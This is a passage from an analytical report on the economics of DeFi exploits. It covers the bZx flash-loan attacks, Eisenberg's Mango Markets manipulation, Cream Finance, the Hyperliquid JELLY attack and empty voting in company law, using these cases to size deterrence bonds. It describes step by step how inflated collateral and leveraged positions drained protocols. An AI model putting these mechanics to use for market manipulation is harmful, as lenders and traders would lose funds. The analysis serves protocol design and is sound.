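The more expensive one was selling too much WBTC. Varma had been puzzled that the attacker sold 112 WBTC when bZx had bought only 51. The first WBTC sold for far more than it would cost to replace, but every sale lowered the price, and the attacker kept selling long after the price had fallen below 39 ETH. In the optimized attack, the attacker sells about 51 WBTC and stops when the pool's price is back at the market level, which leaves nothing for arbitrageurs. *FlashSyn* (2022) presents a tool that searches for profitable sequences of transactions. The tool's version of the attack left the bZx deposit almost unchanged but sold 48 WBTC instead of 112, and nearly doubled the gain.

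The attacker also left some of the lenders' money unused. The optimal deposit would have been just large enough to make bZx lend all its available ETH.

When Qin and colleagues tried the optimized amounts on a copy of the blockchain, the largest deposit that worked was 1,344 ETH, slightly less than their model allowed. They tested only the flash loan transaction, which immediately left the attacker with 1,958 ETH instead of 71. After buying back the WBTC at 39.08 ETH and recovering the collateral, the attacker would have gained about 2,430 ETH in total.

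In the second attack, the attacker bought all the sUSD that Synthetix had for sale but did not push the price far enough. Spending 899 ETH at Uniswap and 547 ETH at Kyber would have raised the gain from 2,381 to 6,324 ETH in the model, and to 6,262 ETH in a test. But the tested transaction needed more computation than Ethereum allowed in one block in February 2020. A version that fit within the limit earned 4,167 ETH.

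Two other studies estimated the best result the first attack could have achieved. *Flashot* used its own optimization model. *On the Just-In-Time Discovery of Profit-Generating Transactions in DeFi Protocols* (2021) ran a search tool on the blockchain's past states and found that the attack had been possible for 69 days before anyone carried it out. It would have been most profitable about a day before it happened.

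| Attack and estimate | Gain (ETH) | Multiple of actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| February 15, actual | 1,194 | 1.0 |
| *Just-In-Time Discovery*, best moment | 2,291 | 1.9 |
| *FlashSyn* | 2,319 | 1.9 |
| Qin and colleagues, model | 2,779 | 2.3 |
| *Flashot* | 2,914 | 2.4 |
| February 18, actual | 2,381 | 1.0 |
| Qin and colleagues, within the 2020 computation limit | 4,167 | 1.8 |
| Qin and colleagues, test without that limit | 6,262 | 2.6 |

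Qin and colleagues put the optimized gains at $829,500 and $1.1 million. The second figure does not match their own optimum of 6,324 ETH, which was worth about $1.8 million at that day's price. The $1.1 million is close to the value of the 4,167 ETH that was achievable at the time.

The profit from a real attack is therefore a lower bound on what was possible. A designer who based a bond on the profit from the first attack would have required about half the amount needed for deterrence, even if detection were certain. The optimized figures may also be too low, because most of them keep the attacker's sequence of steps and change only the amounts, and a different sequence might have taken more. Designers should not count on attackers choosing poor amounts, because ordinary software can find better ones in milliseconds.

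Qin and colleagues concluded that extra capital would not have improved the return on either attack, because the markets and lending pools involved were too small to absorb it. The optimized version of the first attack needs a flash loan of only 3,926 ETH (4,053 ETH in *Flashot*), although dYdX had lent the attacker 10,000 ETH. The optimized version of the second uses 4,963 of the 7,500 ETH available. A trader with about $1 million of their own could have carried out the first attack without a flash loan and made the same profit.

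### Why the return on fees is a poor measure

Qin and colleagues write that both attacks returned more than 500,000%, measured as the gain divided by the transaction fees. By their own figures, only the second did. It gained $634,900 on fees of $118.79, a return of about 534,000%, while the first gained $350,000 on fees of $132.36, a return of about 264,000%.

A rate of return is useful when an investor can put in more money and expect to earn more, which neither attacker could do. The second attacker's gain depended on how much bZx had to lend, so paying $1,000 in gas for the computation instead of $119 would not have increased it. The rate also changes greatly with what one counts as the investment. OpenZeppelin put the initial outlay at around $10 for each attack, which makes the returns more than ten times as high. Neither figure includes the work of finding the flaw and writing the contract,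 which was probably the largest investment.

If gas had been free, the attacker's return would have been infinite, but bZx's lenders would have lost the same amount, and the bond needed to deter the attack would have been almost the same.

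## Borrowing against collateral one has inflated oneself

The second bZx attacker pledged tokens at an inflated price, borrowed more than they were worth and never repaid the loan. Other attackers have since taken much larger sums the same way, by raising the stated value of an asset they held, borrowing sound assets against it and abandoning the debt.

The best-documented case is Mango Markets, a trading and lending platform that lost more than $100 million in about half an hour on October 11, 2022. The trader responsible, Avraham Eisenberg, first put in at least $10 million rather than using a flash loan, then took the platform's money out by borrowing it.

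### Why it pays to abandon the loan

Because the lender has no claim beyond the collateral, a borrower who defaults on a non-recourse loan gains

L − C − M.

Here L is the loan, C is the true value of the pledged assets, and M is what the borrower lost by manipulating the price. For the second bZx attack, this gives the 2,381 ETH that the attacker kept.

A borrower who can walk away from a non-recourse loan in effect holds a put option, the right to sell the collateral to the lender for the amount of the debt. If someone owes $100 against tokens that have fallen to $60, the option is worth $40. Lenders require collateral worth more than the loan so that the option has no value at the start, and they rely on liquidation to close the loan before the option gains any. Inflated collateral defeats both protections, because the option is valuable from the start and the loan looks healthy until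 the price collapses, when liquidators have too little left to sell.

Stricter collateral requirements help only up to a point. If a lender requires collateral worth 150% of the loan, a borrower must inflate the collateral's price by more than half to profit from defaulting, and by somewhat more to cover the cost of manipulation. A 300% requirement would raise the threshold to a tripling of the price, but it would greatly inconvenience honest borrowers. The price that Mango used rose about fourteenfold, well above both thresholds.

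Molly White, who keeps a running record of failures in the crypto industry, describes a recent case in *Moonwell loses $8.7 million to fourth exploit in less than a year* (2026). An attacker pushed up the price of MAMO, a thinly traded token, used it as collateral to borrow various assets from the lending protocol Moonwell, and abandoned the overvalued collateral. Moonwell had already lost $3.7 million and $1.78 million in two earlier attacks on its price oracles.

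### How Eisenberg built his collateral

Mango Markets ran on the Solana blockchain and let users trade perpetual futures on margin. These contracts pay the change in an asset's price and have no expiry date. The buyer holds a long position, which gains when the price rises, and the seller holds a short position, which gains when it falls. One of Mango's contracts followed the price of MNGO, the platform's governance token. Mango also let users borrow against the value of their whole account, including profits on contracts they had not yet closed.

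Two US regulators sued Eisenberg and set out his trades in detail: the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, in the CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and for Civil Monetary Penalties* (2023), and the Securities and Exchange Commission, in the SEC's *Complaint* (2023). According to these documents, he took the following steps:

1. He opened two anonymous accounts at Mango and deposited about 5 million USDC in each.
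2. One account sold the other perpetual futures on 488 million MNGO at 3.82 cents each. The position was worth about $18.7 million, or 3.7 times the deposit in either account.
3. Starting at 6:26 p.m. New York time, he bought MNGO on the three exchanges that fed Mango's oracle. Within about 20 minutes, the price of the perpetual rose from about 4 cents to 54 cents.
4. Using the long account's profit as collateral, he borrowed $114 million in USDC, bitcoin, ether and other assets. This was everything Mango had available to lend.
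5. He moved the assets off the platform and stopped buying MNGO, which soon fell to about 2 cents.

The SEC puts the amount taken at $116 million, and prosecutors put it at about $110 million in the Justice Department's *Indictment* (2023).

Because he was trading with himself, whatever one account gained, the other lost, but each account could lose only what was in it. The table shows what the accounts were worth on paper at different prices, leaving out fees and liquidations.

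| Price of MNGO | Long account | Short account |
|---|---|---|
| 3.82 cents (start) | $5 million | $5 million |
| 4.84 cents | $10 million | $0 |
| 13 cents | $50 million | −$40 million |
| 26 cents | $114 million | −$104 million |
| 54 cents (peak) | $250 million | −$240 million |

Once the price rose above 4.84 cents, the short account was empty, and Eisenberg did not intend to add to it. Any further profit in the long account was therefore a claim that its counterparty would never pay. He did not need to collect it, because Mango accepted it as collateral. When the price fell to 2 cents, the long position was down about $9 million from its starting value, more than the $5 million deposited behind it, so nothing of value secured the loan.

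The table also suggests that the price went higher than it had to. If Mango had lent a full dollar for each dollar in the account, a price of 26 cents would have been enough to borrow $114 million. At the peak, the size of Mango's lending pool limited the loan, so pushing the price further would have gained the attacker nothing.

Perpetual futures gave Eisenberg a much larger position than he could have built by buying the token. Matching it would have meant buying nearly all of the roughly 500 million MNGO in circulation, which would have been slow and extremely expensive. A futures position requires only a counterparty, and he acted as his own. According to the SEC, he bought just over 4.5 million tokens to move the price. He held futures on more than a hundred tokens for every one he bought, so he paid the higher price on only a small fraction of the quantity on which he counted a profit.

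### Three exchanges, all of them thin

bZx had relied on one or two small sources for each price. Mango's oracle averaged three, but a trader with a few million dollars could move all of them. According to the CFTC, MNGO reached 13 cents on the first exchange, 45 cents on the second and 91 cents on the third.

The SEC reproduces Eisenberg's orders on one exchange, apparently the second exchange in the CFTC's account. He first bought about 63,000 tokens at roughly 4 cents each, then another 198,000 at an average of 12 cents. Sixty-seven seconds after his first purchase, he bought 25 tokens at 45.5 cents each, for $11 in total. Exchanges generally report the price of the latest trade, so once he had bought up the cheaper offers, this small purchase was enough to set a price more than eleven times his starting price. He later bought 23,000 more tokens at 45.5 cents. The CFTC puts his total spending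 on the second exchange at just over $75,000. About half of that went to a separate standing order at 5 cents.

A different way of combining the prices would have helped only partly. Using the median of the three peaks would have changed little, since it was 45 cents and the average was about 50 cents. If Mango had used the lowest peak, 13 cents, the long account would have been worth about $50 million, still enough to support a loan several times the $10 million the attacker had deposited. He could also have driven the price higher on the exchange where it peaked lowest.

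### What the attack cost and how much of his wealth it needed

Eisenberg's largest outlay was the $10 million he deposited. The regulators do not give a total for his purchases of MNGO, but by their figures, the 4.5 million tokens would have cost about $4.1 million if he had paid the highest price, 91 cents, for all of them. His full outlay was therefore between $10 million and roughly $14 million. Even if he lost all of it, the $114 million loan left him about $100 million ahead.

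Only part of this money was at risk if the plan failed early. If the price had not risen, he could have closed the two futures positions against each other, recovered most of the deposits, and lost money only on the tokens he had bought. He faced more danger later, after the short account had run out of money and before he had withdrawn the loan. If Mango had stopped lending in those minutes, he would have lost the $5 million in the short account and held a large profit that the platform could not pay.

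A flash loan could not have replaced his money, because it lasts for only one transaction and he made the purchases over about 20 minutes through accounts at separate exchanges. He opened one account with a false name and false identification, and another with an anonymous email address and a connection that made him appear to be in Poland.

His own capital therefore mattered more than it did in the bZx attacks. At the peak, the price had risen by about 13 times its starting level, so with leverage of 3.7, each dollar deposited in the long account was worth about $50. With $1,000 in each account, he would have had about $50,000 of collateral, less than he spent moving the price on the second exchange alone. To borrow the full $114 million at that price and leverage, he would have needed to deposit about $2.3 million in the long account, and more if Mango lent less than a dollar per dollar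 of account value.

The gain grew with the attacker's wealth up to that point and no further. An agent with $1,000 could not have carried out this attack alone, but an agent able to borrow $14 million for an evening could. At an annual rate of 10%, a day's interest on $14 million is less than $4,000, which would hardly have discouraged anyone. The difficulty would have been finding someone willing to lend that much without security.

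### Doing the same with a flash loan

On October 27, 2021, a year before the Mango attack, an attacker took about $130 million from Cream Finance, a lending protocol on Ethereum, by borrowing against collateral they had inflated. Flash loans supplied the capital, so the attacker used almost no money of their own.

Cream accepted as collateral shares in a vault, a contract that pools users' tokens and issues shares in the pool. Cream valued each share by dividing the vault's assets by the number of shares. Anyone could raise that value by giving tokens to the vault, but most of the gift would ordinarily benefit other shareholders.

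The attacker got around this by shrinking the vault while keeping a large claim on its shares. They flash-borrowed 500 million DAI from MakerDAO and about $2 billion of ETH from Aave. They used the DAI to buy vault shares, which they pledged to Cream. With the ETH as collateral in a second account, they repeatedly borrowed the shares back and pledged them again, until Cream's records showed about $1.5 billion of pledged shares. They then redeemed shares for the underlying tokens until the vault held only about $8 million. Finally, they sent the vault another $8 million, which doubled the value of every share and added about $1.5 billion to their recorded collateral. This let them repay the flash loans and borrow everything else Cream had to lend.

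Both attackers inflated a large position by manipulating a much smaller amount of assets. Eisenberg moved the price of a few million tokens while holding futures on 488 million, and the Cream attacker doubled an $8 million vault while holding a recorded claim of $1.5 billion. The Cream attacker could complete every step on one blockchain in one transaction, so they needed little money of their own beyond the fees. Whether this kind of attack requires wealth therefore depends on where the lender gets its price. A lender that calculates the price from balances on its own blockchain is exposed to anyone who can take out a flash loan. If it uses slower prices from outside exchanges, the attack is restricted to people who can obtain money for longer than one transaction.

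Flash loans can also contribute to liquidations that leave a debt without enough collateral. In November 2026, someone withdrew about $308,000 from More Markets, a lending protocol on the Flow blockchain, in roughly ten transactions. The security firm Blockaid, cited in EconoTimes' *MORE’s Wrapped Flow (WFLOW) Reserve Loses About $308,000 in Exploit* (2026), linked the withdrawals to a position that was liquidated after a flash loan, leaving such a debt.

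More Markets had suffered a much larger loss in August. White reports in *More Markets exploited for $9.3 million* that an attacker manipulated the protocol's lending logic and emptied its reserve. The developers acknowledged the theft but insisted that the protocol was secure and solvent, which White finds odd. They also said that only 5% of the assets had left Flow. If so, the attacker had moved less than $500,000 of the $9.3 million off Flow. White notes that the developers did not explain how they would stop the rest from leaving.

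### Forging the price instead of moving it

In December 2026, Hydration, a blockchain for DeFi, lost about $2.23 million in an attack that looks similar but needed no market manipulation. According to White, in *Hydration exploited for $2.23 million*, the attacker forged a price update from Wormhole, which supplied Hydration with price data. The false update made Hydration value a small amount of collateral at billions of dollars, and the attacker borrowed against it.

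In the formula, C was small and M was close to zero. Eisenberg made real purchases, and the oracle reported real prices, however briefly they lasted. At Hydration, nobody had traded at the reported price, so neither the depth of the market nor the attacker's access to credit for moving it mattered.

The two weaknesses need different fixes. Hydration needed to check that price messages were genuine, which would not have helped Mango. Mango needed to limit how much it lent against a thinly traded token, and such limits would have helped Hydration too. A cap on borrowing against each type of collateral limits the loss whether an attacker moves the price or forges it.

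### The settlement

The day after the attack, Eisenberg proposed a deal to the holders of Mango's governance tokens. According to the CFTC, he offered to return about $51 million and keep about $65 million as a "bug bounty", a reward that software projects pay to people who report flaws. In exchange, Mango would not pursue criminal investigations or freeze his funds. The token holders eventually approved a deal under which he returned about $67 million and kept about $47 million. Blockworks' *Avi Eisenberg Faces More Charges* reported that they later voted to spend 42 million USDC on reimbursing users.

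Eisenberg and his team kept between $33 million and $37 million after the settlement, net of his outlay. Someone setting a bond should still use the earlier figure of about $100 million, because he agreed to return money only after he had all of it, and a less cooperative attacker might have returned nothing.

### Did he owe the money?

Eisenberg said publicly on October 15 that he and his team had used the protocol "as designed" and believed their actions were legal. The settlement did not bind the US authorities, who arrested him in Puerto Rico on December 26, 2022.

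In 2024, a jury in New York found him guilty of commodities fraud, commodities market manipulation and wire fraud. The Justice Department said this was its first case of open-market manipulation involving cryptocurrency.

On May 23, 2025, the trial judge, Arun Subramanian, overturned all three convictions. He vacated the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had not shown that New York was a proper venue for them, as Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) noted that the government still had to decide whether to retry those two charges. The judge acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud, finding too little evidence that he had made a false statement to Mango.

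The acquittal depended partly on whether a user who "borrows" from a protocol promises to repay. Subramanian found no evidence that Mango had required such a promise. The platform had no terms of service, and in his view its "borrow" button could just as well have been labelled "access collateral". On this reading, the product allowed users to leave without repaying. He also rejected the argument that Eisenberg had misrepresented his collateral by pressing the button, because Mango's own software had measured its value.

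Prosecutors appealed the acquittal. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* describes their brief, filed on December 22, 2025, in which they argued that the ordinary meaning of "borrow" includes an intention to repay. They added that Mango's user guide told borrowers to pay interest and keep their accounts above a minimum level of health until they repaid. They also disputed that automation made the case special, pointing out that people could change or pause Mango's software and comparing it to the programs banks use to approve loans. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. Eisenberg was meanwhile serving a four-year sentence on a separate charge.

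The acquittal, which supporters of "code is law" welcomed, gives only limited support to their view that anything a protocol's software permits is allowed. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that the judge did not treat Mango's rules as relevant to trades on other platforms. He assessed Eisenberg's purchases of MNGO there by their effect on the wider market. An attacker who has to move prices on other platforms may therefore break the law there, whatever the lending protocol allows.

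In separate civil suits, the CFTC treats the perpetual futures as swaps, a type of contract it regulates, and the SEC argues that MNGO was a security. Both asked the court to make Eisenberg give up his gains and pay penalties. If claims like these succeed, a borrower can owe more than the collateral even when the protocol's loan is non-recourse, so a bond doesn't have to provide all of the deterrence. But a court can collect only from someone it can identify and reach. Eisenberg had defended his trades in public, whereas Hydration resorted to offering its attacker 10% of the stolen assets for returning the rest.

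## Leveraged positions whose losses fall on others

Eisenberg profited at Mango because one of his two accounts could lose only the money he had put into it. A similar limit exists on any exchange where traders can take leveraged positions anonymously. When a position loses more than the trader deposited, someone else has to cover the difference.

### Where a trader's loss stops

A trader who deposits margin m and chooses leverage k holds a position worth k × m. If the price moves against the trader by a fraction r, the position loses k × m × r. The trader's own loss stops at m, which happens when r reaches 1/k. Beyond that point, other people bear a loss of

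m × (k × r − 1).

*Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) gives the example of a trader who deposits $1,000 and buys perpetual futures worth $10,000. The exchange plans to liquidate the position once the price falls 9%, when $100 of the margin is left. If the price drops 12% before the exchange can sell, the position loses $1,200. The trader loses the $1,000 deposit, and the exchange is $200 short.

Exchanges first pay such shortfalls from an insurance fund, which they can build up from the margin left over after successful liquidations. If the fund runs out, many use auto-deleveraging, in which they close profitable positions on the other side of the market and use those traders' gains to cover the remaining shortfall. Chitra points out that this encourages traders to take more risk, because traders with profitable positions pay for the worst losses.

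A trader who takes both sides can turn the shortfall into a profit. Suppose the same trader puts $1,000 into a second account and sells $10,000 of the same futures. After the 12% drop, the second account has gained $1,200 and the first has lost $1,000. The trader is $200 ahead, which equals the exchange's shortfall. A 12% rise would produce the same profit with the accounts reversed. The trader only needs the price to move too far or too fast for the exchange to close the losing position in time. Such moves are rare in a deep market, but the trader may be able to cause one in a thin market.

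### A vault that takes over failing positions

Hyperliquid is a large exchange for perpetual futures that runs on its own blockchain. According to Hyperliquid's *Liquidations*, the exchange first tries to close a failing position by trading on the open market. If that fails and the margin keeps shrinking, a shared vault takes over the position and its remaining margin. The vault is part of the Hyperliquidity Provider (HLP), a pool whose depositors share its profits and losses.

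In March 2025, a trader got out of a very large position that would have been hard to sell by leaving Hyperliquid's HLP vault to bear the cost of selling it. The Block's *HYPE drops 8.5% amid $4 million HLP vault loss* reported that the trader had deposited 15.23 million USDC and built a long position of 160,234 ETH, worth about $307 million. The trader withdrew profits from the account until too little margin was left, and Hyperliquid liquidated the position. Hyperliquid put the trader's profit at about $1.8 million and HLP's loss over 24 hours at about $4 million, and said there had been no exploit or hack.

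Hyperliquid lowered its leverage limits and began requiring traders who withdrew money to leave margin worth at least 20% of their positions. A 20% margin covers a 20% price move, but later that month attackers chose a token whose price they could move much further.

### The JELLY attack

JELLY was a joke token with a total market value of around $10 million, according to OAK Research's *Hyperliquid and the JELLY attack* (2025). On March 26, the attack on Hyperliquid proceeded as follows:

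1. The attackers sold JELLY futures worth about $4.1 million from one account and bought nearly the same amount with two others, at 0.95 cents per token.
2. About ten minutes later, they withdrew their spare margin and let the exchange liquidate the short position.
3. The market was too thin to absorb it, so the vault took over a short position in about 398 million tokens.
4. Heavy buying pushed the price of JELLY to more than four times its starting level. The vault's losses grew, and so did the profits on the attackers' two long accounts.

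Hyperliquid reported a position of 4 million USDC. The $4.1 million figure comes from Arkham's *JELLYJELLY Exploit on Hyperliquid* (2025), and the timing and token counts come from a community timeline, *2025-26-03_Incident*.

Estimates of the vault's largest paper loss range from about $12 million (OAK Research) to $13.5 million (CoinDesk, 2025). JELLY peaked at around 5 cents, and by the timeline's figures it would have had to reach about 74 cents, almost 80 times its starting price, to use up the roughly $290 million that HLP held. The timeline nonetheless describes the attack as a threat to the whole of HLP.

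Auto-deleveraging should have limited the damage much earlier. Hyperliquid explained that the liquidation vault shared its collateral with the rest of HLP, so the loss never looked large enough to trigger auto-deleveraging. If it had, the exchange would have closed positions on the other side under the rules in Hyperliquid's *Auto-deleveraging*, starting with those that combined the largest gains and the highest leverage. Many of these would probably have belonged to the attackers, since they had bought before the price rose. Their gain would then have come largely out of the margin they had lost on the short position. Pooling collateral made HLP better able to absorb a loss, but it also increased the amount the attackers could win.

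### Discretion as a defense

A little over two hours after the attackers opened their positions, Hyperliquid's validators voted to delist JELLY. They settled every contract at 0.95 cents, the attackers' starting price, although the last market price was about 3.76 cents. At the market price, the attackers' long positions would have made about $12 million, and the vault would have lost more than $10 million. At 0.95 cents, the long positions made nothing, and the vault gained about $700,000 because it had taken over the short at 1.13 cents.

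Arkham found that the attackers had deposited $7.17 million and withdrawn about $6.26 million, with $900,000 still in the two long accounts. If they recovered that money, they roughly broke even on Hyperliquid; otherwise, they lost about $0.9 million. These figures leave out any gain or loss on JELLY they bought elsewhere. The foundation that supports Hyperliquid refunded other traders with long positions as if they had closed at the market price, but excluded accounts it had flagged as suspicious.

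The intervention worked because the attackers' profit was still on the exchange. By contrast, Eisenberg had moved his loan off Mango soon after taking it, and a flash loan attack is over before anyone can vote. The intervention also required people with the power to override the price. Chitra thinks a fully decentralized exchange could hardly have responded this way. OAK Research defends the decision, arguing that Hyperliquid had never hidden that a small group could act in an emergency.

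Arkham is more critical because the decision showed that a few people could overrule the exchange's automatic rules. They could use the same power to cancel an honest trader's profit. Validators have to judge whether a price rise is manipulation, and they may not be neutral when their own exchange stands to lose millions.

Discretion to intervene also does little to reduce the bond an attacker should have to post. Suppose the JELLY attackers had expected the validators to intervene half the time. Failure would have cost them at most about $0.9 million on the exchange, and success would have earned them more than $11 million after the margin lost on the short. Their expected gain would still have been around $5 million, before the cost of pushing up the price.

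Hyperliquid replaced some of this discretion with rules. It limited the share of HLP's money available to the liquidation vault, set a loss threshold for auto-deleveraging, and tied maximum position sizes more closely to a token's market value. On October 10, 2025, during a market crash, the exchange used auto-deleveraging to close $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes. Chitra estimates that the exchange took $45 million to $51.7 million more from profitable traders than it needed to cover the losses. Under automatic rules, validators don't have to choose a price after the fact, but traders who didn't cause the losses can still bear them.

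### Harming a staking pool and betting against it

*Your Loss is My Gain* (Yang, Yaish et al., 2026) simulates an attack in which the leveraged position could last for weeks. The attack targets liquid staking pools, which collect ETH from users, run validators with it and issue a token representing each user's share. The paper compares six pools' yields with the later prices of their tokens, measured in ETH, over 1,000 days. Higher yields tended to precede higher returns over the next 180 days, with correlations from 0.11 for Mantle to 0.65 for Coinbase. The attack requires that cutting a pool's yield would lower its token's price, which these correlations do not establish.

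The attacker first reduces the pool's yield by causing it to propose fewer blocks. Ethereum chooses each block's proposer at random, but a validator can slightly influence later choices by skipping or withholding its own block. In the simulations, an attacker with 20% of all staked ETH cut another 20% pool's block proposals by about 8.3%.

The attacker also sells the pool's token short: they pledge ETH to a lending protocol, borrow the token, sell it for ETH and hope to buy it back more cheaply. They can pledge the ETH from each sale and borrow again. With initial collateral C, loan-to-value ratio ρ and n further rounds of borrowing, the total short position is

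N = ρ × C × (1 − ρⁿ⁺¹) / (1 − ρ).

Yang and colleagues use C = 100 ETH, ρ = 0.93 and n = 6, which gives a position of about 529 ETH. If the attacker borrows q tokens, sells them at P_sell and buys them back at P_buy after time T, the profit is

q × (P_sell − P_buy) − N × i × T,

where i is the interest rate on the borrowed tokens. If the token's price rises by 2.15% against ETH, the lender's rules allow liquidation, and the model assumes that the attacker loses all 100 ETH.

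The researchers ran 10,000 trials for each of three pools. They assumed the attacker controlled 25% of all staked ETH and reduced the pool's yield by 4%. They calculated the change in the token's price by multiplying the lost yield by a sensitivity estimated from past prices, then adding random noise. The expected profit ranged from 0.80 ETH for Rocket Pool's token to 5.46 ETH for Coinbase's, and the chance of any profit ranged from 58% to 92%. Honest staking would have earned 0.49 ETH on the same 100 ETH over 60 days.

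The attack is unprofitable or not worthwhile in several cases. The attack on Rocket Pool loses money on average when price sensitivities are estimated over 90 days instead of 60. Even with the 60-day estimates, its expected profit is close to zero if trading costs reach 0.2% per trade. To do better than honest staking, an attacker would have to reduce Mantle's yield by 22% or Lido's by 33%, far more than the assumed 4%. Binance's threshold of 5.35% is also above 4%, although the study describes it as within reach.

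The 4% figure may be much too high. Yang and colleagues calculate it as a share of the pool's revenue. The attack removes 16% of the rewards for proposing blocks, which make up about a quarter of that revenue. For a pool that yields 3% a year, losing 4% of revenue lowers the yield by only 0.12 percentage points. But the price sensitivities appear to come from the yield itself, so using 4% in the formula would mean that the yield falls by four percentage points, more than its entire value. With a fall of 0.12 points, the short position on Coinbase's token would gain only about 0.2 ETH before costs, while borrowing for 60 days at the study's interest rate of 2.17% would cost about 1.9 ETH. If this reading is right, the attack loses money in the main scenario.

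"Low stake" in the paper's title also means low only compared with the third or more of all stake needed for the most serious attacks on Ethereum. A 25% share was about 9.3 million ETH, slightly more than Lido, the largest pool, controlled. The model leaves out the attacker's losses from skipping blocks because they were close to zero in many of the simulations. But at a 3% yield, that much stake earns about 46,000 ETH in 60 days, and losing 0.01% of this would cost 4.6 ETH, most of the highest expected profit. The attacker could make a larger bet, but would then have to sell more tokens without pushing down the price too early.

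### What it costs to hold a position

Unlike a flash loan borrower, the holder of a leveraged position has to pay to keep it open and can lose the margin if the price moves the wrong way. The holder may pay interest, as in the staking attack, or funding payments, which traders on one side of a perpetual futures market regularly make to the other side to keep the contract's price close to the asset's.

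Time also gives other people a chance to notice an attack. According to the community timeline, the JELLY attackers spent about ten days testing deposits, withdrawals and small positions on Hyperliquid, where the activity was publicly recorded. During one test they tried to withdraw about $700,000, apparently to force a liquidation, and failed. On the day of the attack, other traders saw the price rising and bought JELLY futures too, which added to the vault's difficulties.

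As at Mango, the JELLY attackers had to post margin, which kept their gain closer to their own wealth than in a flash loan attack. Their paper profit of $12 million was about 1.7 times their deposits. CoinDesk, citing the analytics firm Lookonchain, reported that a trader behind the attack also held $4.85 million of JELLY.

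## Votes without ownership in company law

Companies had to deal with votes on borrowed shares long before an attacker used borrowed tokens against Beanstalk. Most US public companies give each share one vote, so shareholders who approve a harmful decision lose money in proportion to their votes. Hu and Black (2006), in *The New Vote Buying*, warned that it had become easy for investors to hold votes without this financial risk. Such investors can influence a decision while others bear the losses.

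### Empty voting and hidden ownership

Hu and Black (2006), in *Hedge Funds, Insiders, and the Decoupling of Economic and Voting Ownership*, define economic ownership as the return a person earns on a company's shares, either by owning them or through a contract tied to their price. An empty voter is someone whose voting rights substantially exceed their economic ownership. That ownership can be zero, or negative if the voter gains when the share price falls. Other assets can also give a voter a reason to want the company to do badly. For example, someone with votes in a company that is planning a takeover may own a large stake in the target and gain if the company overpays.

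In the reverse case, hidden ownership, an investor has the economic exposure without the formal votes, does not disclose it, and can probably get the votes when needed. In May 2001, the hedge fund Perry Corp. sold 31 million shares in Rubicon, a New Zealand company, to two derivatives dealers. It kept its exposure through equity swaps, contracts under which the dealers paid Perry if the share price rose and Perry paid them if it fell. Perry then reported that it no longer held 5% of Rubicon. In July 2002, just before a shareholders' meeting, it ended the swaps, took the shares back and disclosed a 16% stake. The New Zealand courts ruled that Perry had not been required to disclose its exposure while the swaps were in place.

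### How to get a vote without the risk

A company sets a record date for each meeting, and whoever holds a share on that date may vote it. An investor can borrow shares for the purpose:

1. Shortly before the record date, the investor gives a lender cash collateral, generally 102% of the shares' value, and receives the shares.
2. The investor holds the shares on the record date and so gets the votes.
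3. The investor returns the shares and recovers the collateral, with most of the interest it has earned.

The lender keeps the gains and losses on the shares throughout, and the borrower passes on any dividends.

An investor can also buy shares and hedge them with an equity swap that pays when the price falls. If the shares drop by $2, the bank on the other side of the swap pays the investor $2. Options can achieve much the same result.

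A shareholder who sells between the record date and the meeting can also vote without owning the shares. Christoffersen, Geczy and colleagues (2007), in *Vote Trading and Information Aggregation*, found a median gap of 54 days between the two dates in the United States.

Someone who borrows shares and then sells them has a reason to harm the company. Suppose a company has 1 million shares priced at $10, and a proposal would reduce the price to $9. An investor borrows 100,000 shares over the record date, sells them afterward for $1 million and can still cast 10% of the votes. If the proposal passes, the investor buys 100,000 shares for $900,000, returns them to the lender and keeps $100,000, minus fees. The company loses $1 million in value. An ordinary owner of 100,000 shares would lose $100,000 if the proposal passed, and so would vote against it.

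Hu and Black describe a 2006 case in Hong Kong that apparently followed this pattern. Henderson Land had offered a premium to buy out the minority shareholders of Henderson Investment, who owned 25% of the company. Holders of 10% of the minority's shares, or about 2.5% of all shares, could block the deal. Holders of 2.7% of all shares voted against it, and the share price fell 17%. A hedge fund had apparently borrowed shares before the record date, voted against the buyout and sold the shares short. If one fund borrowed and sold the full 2.7% before the fall, it gained about 0.5% of the company's market value, while the minority's shares lost about nine times as much.

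### Perry Corp. and the Mylan–King merger

The best-documented case led to an SEC order, *In the Matter of Perry Corp* (2009). In July 2004, the drug company Mylan agreed to buy King Pharmaceuticals, another drug company, by giving King's shareholders 0.9 Mylan shares for each King share. The offer was worth 61% more than King's share price at the time. Perry owned 4.3 million King shares and had a paper loss of $20.4 million on them.

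Perry bought more King shares and sold Mylan shares short. If the merger went through, Perry's King shares would become Mylan shares, which it could use to close the short position. King's shares traded below the value of those Mylan shares because the merger might fail. Perry would earn the difference if the merger succeeded.

Mylan's shareholders still had to approve the merger. In September, an activist investor disclosed a 6.8% stake in Mylan and announced opposition to the deal. Within ten days, the gap between the two values had widened from $3.26 to $5.19 per share. Perry then acquired votes to support the merger:

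1. Two banks borrowed 21 million Mylan shares and sold them to Perry, abroad or after hours so that the trades would not appear in public reports.
2. Perry and the banks signed swaps that canceled each side's exposure to Mylan's share price.
3. Perry bought another 5.6 million shares on the open market, which its existing short sales offset.

Perry ended up with 9.89% of Mylan's votes and no economic stake in the company. The shares were worth about $492 million, but Perry paid only $5.76 million for the votes, net of the interest it earned, or about 22 cents each.

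As of November 11, Perry had a $20.4 million loss on King, which completing the merger would have turned into a $21.3 million profit, a difference of $41.7 million. On these figures, the votes were worth buying if they raised the chance of completion by more than about 14 percentage points. Hu and Black point out that the more Mylan overpaid for King, the more Perry would have gained.

Perry needed little of its own money for the votes, but it needed good credit. It financed the shares through a credit line at its broker and posted $58 million of collateral for the swaps. The size of its King position also limited its potential gain, since extra Mylan votes could make the merger more likely but could not make that position larger.

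The vote never took place. King had to correct its accounts, and the companies abandoned the merger in February 2005. The SEC penalized Perry for late disclosure, not for holding votes without ownership. According to the SEC, Perry passed 5% in September 2004 and should have disclosed this by October 3, but waited until November 29. Perry settled without admitting or denying the findings and paid $150,000, less than 1% of the profit it had hoped for. Under the deterrence condition, a penalty that small would not have deterred Perry even if it had been certain.

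### Laxey and British Land

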